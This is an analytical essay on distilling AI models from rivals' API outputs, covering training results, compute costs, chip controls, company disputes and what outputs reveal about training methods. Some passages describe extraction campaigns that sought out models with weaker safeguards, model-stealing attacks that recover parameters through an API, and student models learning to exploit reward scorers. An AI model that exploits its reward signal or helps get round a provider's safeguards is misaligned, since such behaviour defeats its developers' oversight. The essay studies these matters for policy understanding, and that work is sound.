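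Li and colleagues also trained students to match a teacher's full probabilities, which an API customer can't normally get. This raised the smallest student's score on olympiad problems by 4.3 points, but it didn't help the 4-billion-parameter student and lowered the 8-billion-parameter student's score by a point. Each student's teacher was only the next size up, so a much better teacher might have helped more. The result suggests that a follower with a large student loses little by seeing only the teacher's text.

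A model's test scores are a poor guide to how well it teaches. OpenThoughts 3 found QwQ-32B to be a better teacher than R1, although R1 is the stronger model. Lambert reports the same problem with stronger teachers for Olmo 3, a fully open model whose recipe uses the OpenThoughts data. The best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model.

Nobody has a good general explanation. Some models' phrasing may be easier for the student to continue, or the developer may have tuned the rest of the recipe to the old teacher. Lambert also suggests that open-weight models may be easier to distil from because developers can modify them. If so, some of the progress attributed to Claude or GPT may have come from models that anyone can download. However, open projects have much less money for experiments than Alibaba or DeepSeek, and the larger companies may have found unpublished ways of using stronger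 teachers.

A single teacher may not be best at everything. In Chaganti's experiment, a student of a larger teacher, trained with extra synthetic data, used a wider variety of labels. The reasoning teacher's students wrote better summaries but made up more when an article was very short. On 22 such articles, they stayed faithful to the source 55% of the time, compared with 74% for the ordinary teacher's students. So few articles provide only weak evidence, but a student may pick up a fault along with a skill.

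### Trailing, matching and surpassing a teacher

How close a student gets to its teacher depends on where both started, so the last column below gives the share of the original gap that distillation closed.

| Student and teacher | Test | Student before | Student after | Teacher | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, from an open reasoning model of 7 billion parameters (Allouah and colleagues) | GSM8K | 0.8% | 57% | 87% | 65% |
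| The same pair | MATH | 1% | 15% | 62% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Muennighoff and colleagues) | AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, from the same model after reinforcement learning (Kim and colleagues) | MATH-500 | 62.6% | 74.2% | 74.8% | 95% |

In the last row, the student came closest to matching its teacher. Kim and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning, collected its correct solutions, and fine-tuned the original model on them. The original gained almost everything that reinforcement learning had added. When they fine-tuned it on its own correct solutions instead, it improved by less than a point, so the teacher's solutions must have been better examples. This is close to what followers hope for, which is that one party runs the reinforcement learning and another obtains the result from text. But the teacher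 and student here were the same model at different stages. Claude and Qwen differ in size, pretraining and much else, and Llama's scores on MATH show how much of a teacher's ability a less well-matched student can fail to gain.

Training a student purely to imitate its teacher doesn't push it to do better than the teacher, but followers can choose what the student imitates. They can discard the teacher's wrong solutions and train only on the correct ones, and they can use one teacher for mathematics and another for programming. On narrow tasks, students sometimes outperform their teachers. Chaganti mentions a distilled model that beat a much larger teacher at extracting information from biomedical text.

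None of this gives a student solutions that no teacher can produce. The R1 paper reported that distillation worked well, but concluded that going beyond the current frontier may still need more powerful pretrained models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. A follower also trails because collecting outputs, filtering them and training on them takes months. Even if the student matches its teacher perfectly, the teacher's owner may have replaced that model by then.

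### What small students say about large ones

Most of the students described so far have between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. R1 has 671 billion, and the students that matter in the dispute are probably roughly that size or larger.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives one measurement nearer this scale. DeepSeek fine-tuned its 236-billion-parameter V2.5 model on reasoning data from an early model in the R1 series. V2.5's score rose from 74.6% to 83.2% on MATH-500 and from 31.1% to 37.4% on LiveCodeBench, and its answers to the mathematics problems became about twice as long. These are solid gains for a large student, but DeepSeek owned both models and had complete access to the teacher's traces. V2.5 also wasn't a reasoning model, and a company improving a reasoning model today would start from a much better student.

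Anthropic's research on distillation and OpenAI's test with security work may both have used larger student models. But without the students' sizes and scores, Anthropic's finding can't show how much Alibaba gained from 151 million exchanges.

A frontier-scale student will probably gain less than the small ones did. The biggest improvements came from teaching a model to reason at length, which Qwen and Kimi models already do. Their developers have also post-trained them heavily, and Kajitsuka and colleagues found that an already capable student can get worse when it copies a teacher on familiar problems.

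Other considerations point the opposite way. A larger student can follow harder solutions. Tests of school arithmetic can't show what a frontier teacher can do that a cheap one can't, and almost none of these experiments test long agentic tasks, the material the accused companies allegedly collected most. The companies also have far more material and more chips than these experiments used. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body that includes Anthropic and OpenAI, says a student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the follower obtains and how much compute it can use to train on them.

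So the small-student results are strong evidence that text can transfer reasoning skill, but only weak evidence of how much a model like Kimi K3 gains. They are consistent with Lambert and Brand's estimate of a few months in a specific area, and also with a considerably larger gain on agentic work.

### Dangerous abilities and safeguards

Anthropic's September report claims that distillation can pass on dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the training exchanges contain little about those subjects. Anthropic cites only its own research and gives no comparison with the same student before distillation, so readers can't tell how much of the ability came from the teacher and how much the student already had.

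A student model may have learned a good deal of biology in pretraining without being able to apply it reliably. Better general reasoning could plausibly make it more useful for harmful work, just as it does for harmless work. By Kim and colleagues' distinction, though, training on exchanges about unrelated subjects should improve the student's reliability more than it adds to its knowledge.

The published evidence supports a weaker version of the claim. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) found that training open-weight models on a frontier model's seemingly harmless answers in a scientific field could make them more capable of dangerous tasks in that field. Answers from related fields helped much less.

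Zhipu's alleged attempt to collect Fable's cyber skills also supports this. Anthropic says that after giving up on Fable, Zhipu's employees turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model because they considered the safeguards weaker. Zhipu would have had less reason to go to this trouble if exchanges about ordinary programming had taught its model cyber skills equally well.

Anthropic has made three different claims about safeguards in distilled models. In February, it wrote that these models were "unlikely to retain" safeguards, but cited no experiment. In September, it stated without qualification that Claude's safeguards do not transfer. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, says instead that companies have released distilled models without safeguards proportionate to the models' abilities.

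The February and September claims are mostly right. Some of Claude's protection comes from classifiers, separate programs that check requests and responses on Anthropic's side, and training on Claude's text can't reproduce those, however much text there is. The rest comes from Claude's training to refuse certain requests. A student could learn to refuse if its training data contained enough refusals, but a follower that wants solutions to programming problems will collect few refusals and will probably discard those as failed responses.

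A distilled model therefore has whatever safeguards its developer adds, as does a model trained without a teacher. The October claim is about how developers have behaved, and it is the easiest of the three to check because many of the models are public and anyone can test what they refuse. The results would show whether Chinese companies protect their models adequately, but not that distillation is to blame, except to the extent that it gave those companies dangerous abilities sooner.

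## How much compute it saves, and what happens without it

Comparing the reported collection campaigns with the compute used to train a model requires converting exchanges into tokens, and only the providers know how many tokens an exchange contains. In February 2026, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 in Interconnects. At that rate, the 16.4 million exchanges that Anthropic had just attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax would come to roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens.

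That is a lot of text for post-training. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens, though Lambert thinks ten times as many would be reasonable. DeepSeek used only about 4 billion tokens to distill R1 into smaller models, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI compute.

Lambert expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, the smallest campaign, to have a negligible effect on its next model. The number of exchanges alone doesn't establish this, because on his own assumption about their length they contain 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, nearly as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. He may still be right, since grading exchanges are probably shorter than average and DeepSeek already had plenty of reasoning data of its own.

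Anthropic's later figure for Alibaba, 151 million exchanges, gives 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens at the same rate. Alibaba probably got far less usable text than that, because a model working on a long task usually receives the whole conversation so far with each new request, so much of the text is repeated. If a task takes 50 requests and each adds 1,000 tokens, the requests average about 25,000 tokens, the top of Lambert's range, but the finished record is only 50,000 tokens long. If all 151 million exchanges came from tasks like this, they would contain about 150 billion tokens without the repetition, a tenth of the lower estimate. The true figure could be well above or below this, depending on how many requests were part of long tasks and how many were short questions, grading or cleaning.

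### Fine-tuning and pretraining compared

A standard approximation for the compute needed to train a language model is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

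DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, its active parameters, on any one token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining. Fine-tuning the same model on a dataset the size of Olmo 3's and pretraining it from scratch would take

$$C_{\text{fine-tune}} \approx 6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (20 \times 10^{9}) \approx 4.4 \times 10^{21}$$

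$$C_{\text{pretrain}} \approx 6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, so pretraining takes 740 times as much. DeepSeek reports that each trillion tokens of pretraining took 180,000 hours on one H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip made for the Chinese market. The table applies the formula and that rate to the datasets above.

| Text the model trains on | Tokens | Operations | H800 hours | Share of pretraining |
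|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's examples for distilling R1 | 4 billion | 8.9 × 10²⁰ | 720 | 0.03% |
| A set the size of Olmo 3's | 20 billion | 4.4 × 10²¹ | 3,600 | 0.14% |
| Moonshot and MiniMax, February, low | 150 billion | 3.3 × 10²² | 27,000 | 1% |
| Moonshot and MiniMax, February, high | 400 billion | 8.9 × 10²² | 72,000 | 3% |
| Alibaba, May to July, low | 1.5 trillion | 3.3 × 10²³ | 270,000 | 10% |
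| Alibaba, May to July, high | 3.8 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 684,000 | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3's pretraining | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2,664,000 | 100% |

These figures are rough, because a developer may train on a fine-tuning set several times and long examples use the chips less efficiently. But even if the 20-billion-token set took ten times the listed compute, that would be less than 2% of the compute used for pretraining.

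A company that already has a strong pretrained model can train it on a teacher's outputs with very little compute. Without such a model, a company saves almost no compute by distilling, because it still has to do the pretraining. It could start from a published model instead, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, but then it avoids pretraining by using someone else's weights, not by distilling.

Distillation might still reduce the amount of pretraining a follower needs, if a smaller model with a good teacher can match a larger model without one. Epoch AI looked for evidence of this in R1's students. On MATH, they matched other models that had used hundreds of times or more their pretraining compute, but on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the saving was only several-fold. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on MATH against R1's 97.3%, but 33.8% on GPQA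 against 71.5%. (Epoch AI describes these students as matching R1's full probabilities. DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on R1's text, which makes the comparison more relevant to a follower with only API access.)

Epoch AI also considered models with broader abilities, including Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's recipe, so Epoch AI treats a factor of six as an upper limit on the savings from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they come from. People comparing responses preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, although the small models do worse on tasks that require remembering many facts. OpenAI also had full access to the teacher models.

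From this, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The tenfold threshold matters because Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The evidence is thin, and it mixes savings in tokens with savings in parameters, which are hard to convert into each other. The leaders also distil their own models, including unreleased ones, so distillation narrows the gap by less than the follower's savings alone would suggest. Lambert recalls in Interconnects that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was once ahead of its larger Opus, which he attributes largely to distillation from internal versions of Opus.

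### Where the savings come from

The follower most directly saves the compute needed to write the training data, because the provider's chips do that work. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a third as many as training on it. If the teacher were the same size as DeepSeek-V3, writing 20 billion tokens would take about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations. If it were ten times as large, writing them would take 1.5 × 10²², more than three times as many as fine-tuning the student.

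A follower also buys more compute than the amount of text it keeps would suggest. Lambert says that most distillation uses many tokens from a model to refine existing data into a few good ones. For Olmo 3, his team made synthetic data using millions of GPU hours on a government supercomputer and on donated cloud credits. They didn't have that many chips and couldn't have afforded them. DeepSeek-V3's entire official training took 2.8 million GPU hours, so data work can take compute of the same order as pretraining, although the chips differ, so the hours aren't strictly comparable.

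A follower could do the same work with an open-weight model on its own chips, so the compute saved depends on how much better the frontier model is at the task. The saving may be close to zero for cleaning web pages, but it could be very large for problems that an open-weight model solves once in a hundred attempts, as in Dullien's example.

The compute a follower saves by avoiding failed experiments is harder to estimate. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, and only a minority for the final training runs that produce a finished model. A follower might skip some experiments if it can see from a teacher's outputs what good work on a task looks like. But Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which limits how much experimentation they can have avoided. Distilling also requires its own experiments, because the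 strongest model is often not the best teacher.

Fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions also gives reinforcement learning a better start. Reinforcement learning wastes the compute it spends on a question when every attempt fails. With DeepSeek's 16 attempts per question, a model that solves a question 1% of the time will fail all of them about 85% of the time, since $0.99^{16} \approx 0.85$. If fine-tuning first raises its success rate to 10%, the share of groups with at least one success rises from about 15% to 81%.

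That makes early training on such a question more than five times as efficient. The advantage shrinks as training proceeds, because a model without a teacher also improves once it has had some successes. A teacher saves little compute on questions the model already solves fairly often.

### Why the follower still needs its own chips

Even a student with a good start must generate its own attempts during reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of compute. Lambert and Brand recall that Thinking Machines' final run involved something like 20 to 40 million attempts. At an assumed 10,000 tokens each, that is 200 to 400 billion tokens. A model with 37 billion active parameters would need two operations per parameter to generate each token and six more to train on it, for a total of 5.9 × 10²² to 1.2 × 10²³ operations. That is 13 to 27 times the compute needed for fine-tuning on 20 billion tokens,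 and none of it can run on the teacher's chips.

By this count, learning from the attempts takes three times as many operations as writing them, yet Lambert says generation takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning. Both can be right because chips work far below their top speed when a model writes one token at a time, so writing can take longer even though it uses fewer operations. Developers also discard some attempts without training on them. A run of this kind therefore takes more chip time than the count of operations suggests.

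A follower could still send the attempts to a rival's model for grading. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade against a rubric. Lambert thinks it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek did this during a live reinforcement learning run, because the company had spread its access over so many accounts. It may have been testing rubrics or building a dataset to train its own grader.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

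The best-known evidence that followers can manage with little compute is DeepSeek's published cost for V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* breaks this cost down as follows, at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
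| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek-V3's reported GPU hours are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict the compute needed to train a model of this design, and got 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and about 2.5 million GPU hours. The design can also explain the saving over other models of the time, without secret training on another model's outputs. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU hours on better chips, 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token, also about 11 times as many as the 37 billion DeepSeek-V3 uses. Both companies trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the formulas predict roughly this difference from the models' designs alone.

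But the $5.6 million covers only the final run. DeepSeek's report says it excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure is a rental price for 2.8 million chip-hours, so it also leaves out salaries and the cost of owning a cluster of 2,048 chips. It doesn't cover R1 either, which DeepSeek released a month later. V3 learned some of its reasoning from an early R1-series model, and the 5,000 chip-hours counted for post-training are very unlikely to include the work of developing that model. People still compared the figure with American companies' total spending, even though DeepSeek's report had disclosed the main omission at the time.

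NSA, CISA and FBI add that the figure leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek took from other models. The report's own numbers put a rough limit on that cost. At the speed of pretraining, 5,000 hours is enough to train on about 28 billion tokens. If American models had written all of them and DeepSeek had paid an illustrative $10 per million, the data would have cost $280,000, or 5% of the published cost. If DeepSeek had also thrown away nine responses for every one it kept, the data would have cost $2.8 million, or half the published cost.

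So buying outputs could have been a noticeable expense, but it can't explain why V3's pretraining was so cheap, unless DeepSeek also pretrained on large amounts of bought text, which it denies. The agencies may instead mean what the same data would have cost to produce without a teacher. That could be much more, and nobody has estimated it.

Epoch AI estimates that R1's total training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. It also warns that many claims about how cheap R1 was are overstated. Part of the difference would come from V3's efficient design and part from DeepSeek arriving later, so even an accurate ratio wouldn't show how much compute distillation saved.

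### Does distillation need advanced chips?

Anthropic claims both that distillation undermines export controls and that extraction at scale "requires access to advanced chips", which the controls restrict.

Taken literally, the second claim is wrong. Extraction means sending requests and storing responses, which ordinary servers can do, while the advanced chips that generate the responses belong to the provider. Fine-tuning needs some advanced chips, but not many. At DeepSeek's rate, 256 H800s could train V3 on 20 billion tokens in about 14 hours, and DeepSeek's whole cluster could process the upper February estimate of 400 billion tokens in a day and a half. For the newest models, memory may be a tighter limit than speed. Brand says that just loading Kimi K3 takes a full server of Nvidia's recent B300 chips.

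Anthropic's claim is much better if "extraction" includes turning the outputs into a competitive model. That requires a strong pretrained student model, experiments and large-scale reinforcement learning, all of which use the follower's own compute. According to The Information, as cited in KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), Nvidia chips in other countries were decisive in developing Kimi K3, which American officials cite as a product of distillation.

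Companies can also use Chinese chips. Meituan says it made its LongCat model using only Chinese chips, and Brand thinks this is very likely true. Chinese chips are also useful for generating text, which makes up much of reinforcement learning. Controls on American chips limit such a company only to the extent that Chinese manufacturers can't supply enough chips to replace them.

Anthropic's two claims can both be true, because outputs replace chips at some stages of development, but a company still needs chips to train on them. A company short of chips can generate its data on the provider's chips, which weakens the controls. But it needs a substantial training programme to make good use of that data, and the controls still restrict that. Lambert thinks getting into a forbidden API is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of GPUs.

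Tighter chip controls might therefore make companies distil more, which is roughly what happened inside ByteDance. Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern*, which summarizes a report by the Chinese journalist Luo Yihang, describes a debate there around the end of 2025. American companies were then installing large numbers of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which ByteDance couldn't buy. Some of its researchers argued that it should make up for the shortage by using frontier models' outputs to learn which approaches worked, instead of trying them all itself.

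The case for export controls doesn't depend on Anthropic's claim about extraction. If pretraining and reinforcement learning use most of the compute, limiting chips limits what a follower can do, whether or not it has a teacher model to learn from. Lambert thinks restricting GPU sales would have far more effect than trying to restrict distillation. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips, never money. But *Rethinking LLM Advancement* takes V3 as evidence that even strict hardware controls can't stop progress completely, because efficient designs also let a company do more with the chips it has.

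### Z.ai and Moonshot in late 2026

By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had made their models harder to distil, and the effect on followers gives some indication of how much they had depended on those models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story of 26 November, reports that Z.ai had missed its target of releasing GLM-5.5 that month. One person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.ai had hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the person said new American limits on overseas computing could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

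"Partly" allows for other causes, and some are obvious. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model on which Z.ai built GLM-5.4, the version it released that week. A jump of that size strains a company's training systems. Lambert suspected that a similar jump had left Kimi K3's post-training unpolished. Constantin (2026) notes in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Z.ai was also bringing a data centre with Chinese chips into use. Software written for Nvidia's chips takes work to adapt to others. AI companies also often miss internal deadlines for mundane reasons.

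If the safeguards had caused the entire slip from November to the end of the year, they would have delayed Z.ai by about a month. That modest effect fits Lambert and Brand's view of distillation as worth a few months in particular areas. But Z.ai presumably still had outputs it had collected before the safeguards improved. It could also meet a deadline by accepting a weaker model, in which case the date wouldn't reflect the safeguards' full effect.

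Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. If so, the company's researchers found a way to save substantial compute in the same months that distillation became harder.

Moonshot's case has a clearer figure, but it measures the effect of losing access to chips. Moonshot rents computing abroad to train its models, and people familiar with the company told Reuters that losing that access entirely could stretch the usual six months between major releases to 12 or more. Kimi K4 would then arrive around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has tried to rent more computing in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

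As for outputs, a person familiar with the company said that the safeguards had slowed its work, without estimating the delay, and that it had begun to distil Google's and Meta's latest models instead. This loss isn't comparable to the one in the 12-month forecast, which assumes that Moonshot loses all its overseas computing, whereas in practice it lost easy access to two teacher models and found two more. Moonshot may well need chips more than it needs teacher models, but this comparison doesn't establish that.

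The people who spoke to Reuters may have had their own motives. An employee may prefer to blame Washington for a late model, and a company that wants help from Beijing or a softer US rule has reason to describe the harm as severe. Moonshot and Z.ai didn't immediately comment.

The next releases won't settle the question, because the limits on overseas computing took effect on 19 November, while the safeguards were still getting stronger. If Kimi K4 is late or disappointing, either change could plausibly be the reason.

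### ByteDance's ban

ByteDance comes closer to a test of what happens without distillation, because it reportedly chose to stop while it still had large amounts of compute. By Luo's account, the company began checking how its staff used OpenAI's API in April 2023, and its model team then banned GPT-generated text from training data. It later measured how closely samples of its own models' outputs resembled GPT's, partly to catch annotators who had secretly used GPT for their work.

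Researchers on Seed, ByteDance's AI team, asked to relax the rule at least three times:

- After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, some of them wanted to add American models' responses to Seed's training data, while keeping its own pretraining and methods.
- Around the end of 2025 came the argument about Blackwell chips.
- After Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, they proposed collecting reasoning traces, code and records of tool use on a large scale. As a compromise, they suggested using only open-weight models, which ByteDance could run on its own servers without false accounts.

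Management refused each time. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, also rejected the compromise, and Seed then explicitly banned distillation from open-weight models such as K3. Seed's researchers may still distil ByteDance's own models.

Accounts of the reason for the ban differ. The Information reported that one motive was to avoid more trouble with the US government over TikTok. Luo's sources said TikTok had almost no influence on the decision and that Zhang wanted Seed to learn to reach the frontier by itself. The Standard's *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation The Paper reports* quotes Zhang calling for "long-termism and delayed gratification". The ban's scope is also uncertain. TechNode's *Zhang Yiming says ByteDance's Seed team won't rely on AI distillation* (2026) notes that the reported statement was to the Seed team and didn't establish a companywide ban on every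 form of distillation.

The result looks like good evidence that distillation matters. Smaller rivals have surpassed ByteDance's best models, as Semafor's *ByteDance forbids distillation of rival AI models* (2026) also reports. Moonshot has much less money and compute than ByteDance, yet Kimi K3 is in the same broad range as the leading American models. Seed's researchers, who knew their training process better than any outsider, thought a teacher model's outputs would quickly improve their models.

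They were guessing, however, about both their own prospects and their rivals' methods. In 2025 they suspected that DeepSeek had used American models' outputs to train R1, which remains unproven. They also expected benchmark scores and users' impressions to improve fastest, but these aren't the same as general ability. ByteDance's language models appeared on few international leaderboards, so outsiders can't easily tell how far behind they were.

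ByteDance differs from Moonshot in other ways that could explain the gap. Moonshot's researchers concentrate on a single model, while ByteDance also runs enormous consumer products and trained a successful video model, Seedance 2.0, on large numbers of the weaker H20 chips that Nvidia could sell in China. Epoch AI guesses that ByteDance's Doubao Pro and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 got less out of their training compute than other models did. Musk has acknowledged that xAI partly distilled OpenAI's technology, so a company can use its compute inefficiently whether or not it distills.

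The story also suits ByteDance, since a principled refusal to distil is a more flattering explanation for falling behind than weaker research. Seed's researchers had proposed a much better test, adding frontier models' responses to an otherwise unchanged training process, but ByteDance's management turned them down.

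## Whether outputs give away secret methods

Some ByteDance researchers hoped to learn from frontier models' outputs which training approaches worked. Outputs can reveal some of a developer's secrets more fully than others.

The *parameters* are the trained numbers that make up the model. The *recipe* is how the developer produced them, including the data, the rewards, the order of the training stages, many small settings and a record of what failed. The *behaviour* is what the finished model does when given a request, such as stopping halfway through a proof to check a step.

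Each API response is a sample of the model's behaviour, so a follower that collects enough responses can reproduce much of that behaviour in the areas it asks about. Responses reveal much less about the model's parameters, because many different sets of parameters would produce the same text. They also reveal little about how the model was trained, since different kinds of training can lead to similar behaviour. The US agencies and the Fudan memo therefore disagree less than they seem to, because the agencies' "proprietary functionalities" are behaviour, whereas the memo is about architecture and technique.

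### Recovering parameters through an API

Researchers have recovered some parameters of commercial models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, meaning how many numbers it uses internally to represent each token, and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost under $2,000.

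The final layer is a small part of a large model. In Meta's LLaMA 65B, on which Carlini and colleagues also tested their method, it has about 262 million parameters (a width of 8,192 times a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens), or 0.4% of the total. The method also needed information about token probabilities, which some APIs supplied with the text at the time. After Carlini and colleagues warned the providers, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the method fail or cost more.

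A follower seldom needs the parameters. Carlini and colleagues distinguish *fidelity*, where a copy behaves like the original on every input, from *accuracy*, where it does as well as the original on some kind of task. Companies that distil want accuracy. If a Qwen model could fix as many programs as Claude, Alibaba would gain nothing by making it reproduce Claude's mistakes.

### Learning o1's skill without its method

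OpenAI's o1 is a good test of whether a model's behaviour reveals how it was trained, because many people tried to work out o1's training method. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the announcement of 12 September 2024, disclosed that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught o1 to use its reasoning trace productively, and that o1 did better with more of this training and more time to think. Three weeks later, OpenAI researchers gave a public talk, also titled *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), about how the training had led o1 to split problems into steps and correct its errors. They kept the details of the training secret. Jason Wei of OpenAI wrote "I cannot spill the secret" about the smaller o1-mini, in a post quoted in *o1-mini is the most surprising research result I've seen*.

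Outsiders could still make a good guess at how OpenAI trained o1 from its test results. The model had improved greatly in mathematics and code, where a program can check an answer, and hardly at all in creative writing. The analysis *o1 a technical primer* inferred that OpenAI had probably relied heavily on automatic checking during training. DeepSeek later got R1-Zero to reason using rewards based on such checks, so the method works, whether or not OpenAI used it.

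Other guesses were less useful. *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes two attempts to reproduce o1. In the first, the researchers tried to work out their own method. They used a program to explore many solution paths as a branching tree, then assembled training examples that included wrong turns and their corrections. In the second, they prompted o1-mini to write long solutions and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-72B on tens of thousands of them. Reuters' example of Chinese researchers training on o1's answers comes from the same project.

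The second attempt was simpler and worked well. The student model solved 13 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, one more than o1-preview, the early version of o1. But the teacher model, o1-mini, solved 21, as *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) points out.

Huang and colleagues had acquired part of o1's skill but still had to guess at its method. They thought the real breakthrough probably lay in how o1 used extra thinking time and in "search optimization". OpenAI hasn't published enough to show whether they were right. R1-Zero, released two months later, needed no search algorithm, and DeepSeek had tried one common kind of search without success.

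Their student model also learned to write as though it were consulting a search engine, which it didn't have. It sometimes did this on factual questions and made up the results.

### R1-Zero's independent recipe

DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the right place, but did not reward checking or backtracking directly. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model's responses still grew longer during training, and at one point it suddenly began writing "wait" much more often as it reconsidered its work.

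Someone who saw only R1-Zero's outputs would see accurately what the model did. But they might reasonably, and wrongly, conclude that DeepSeek had trained it on examples of self-correction like those Huang and colleagues built in their first attempt.

The model's outputs also wouldn't have shown the smaller training decisions. After 8,200 training steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and the model's performance jumped. DeepSeek had also tried training a network to score individual reasoning steps, but the model learned to exploit the scores, and the benefit didn't justify the compute. Other companies know about these decisions because DeepSeek published them, and they can avoid repeating the ones that failed.

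At a minimum, DeepSeek learned from o1 that the goal was reachable. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one company makes a breakthrough, others realize they can do it too and try much harder. Several companies released reasoning models within months of o1, and Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the approach in about two weeks.

DeepSeek's first public reasoning model, an early relative of R1, came out about ten weeks after o1-preview. OpenAI's actual lead was longer. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding* noted that the full o1 was already well ahead of o1-preview, and OpenAI had presumably finished its research some time before announcing it.

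R1-Zero had some indirect exposure to OpenAI's models, because its base model was trained on web pages that included their answers. DeepSeek therefore ran a control experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025. Alibaba's own post-trained version scored 7.9% and 4.6%, and GPT-4o scored 9.3% on AIME 2024.

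These scores are far below R1-Zero's 77.9%, but the model is also much smaller. The control shows that a model can learn to reason better without having read any of o1's text, but it can't show what DeepSeek's researchers had learned from o1's announcement. DeepSeek's wording doesn't make clear whether the experiment predated o1 or only the Qwen model did. If the experiment did, DeepSeek was following this approach before OpenAI showed that it worked. DeepSeek published its reinforcement learning algorithm in February 2024, which suggests it was at least close to doing so.

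I think R1-Zero is strong evidence that a capable company can find a recipe for itself without training on a rival's reasoning traces, but weaker evidence that DeepSeek would have found one as quickly if OpenAI had kept o1 entirely secret.

### Borrowed judgement and help with research

A follower can learn more about a developer's choices by asking the developer's model to grade answers. Suppose Anthropic has trained Claude to prefer a short, correct answer to a long one with a small error. A follower can ask Claude to compare thousands of pairs of answers, then train a scoring network to predict which answers Claude will prefer. If the follower uses the network's scores as rewards when training its own model, that model will learn some of Anthropic's preferences. The follower then has a working approximation of one part of Anthropic's training method, though it never sees the guidelines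 or data that produced those preferences.

The approximation is useful for only a limited amount of training. DeepSeek used scores based on V3's preferences in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because with more steps the model could learn to exploit the scorer instead of giving better answers. A follower that used Claude's judgement would face the same problem.

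Whoever writes training tasks also passes on judgement about what is worth practising and what counts as success. Anthropic says Zhipu had Claude write tasks, provide solutions and implement tests. Training a GLM model on the solutions is distillation, but the tests are software that Zhipu can use to score its own model's attempts.

Anthropic also says that Alibaba used Claude to help develop reinforcement learning environments and to advance its research on model architecture. This is research help rather than distillation, since Claude contributes working programs or suggestions for experiments, as another engineer would.

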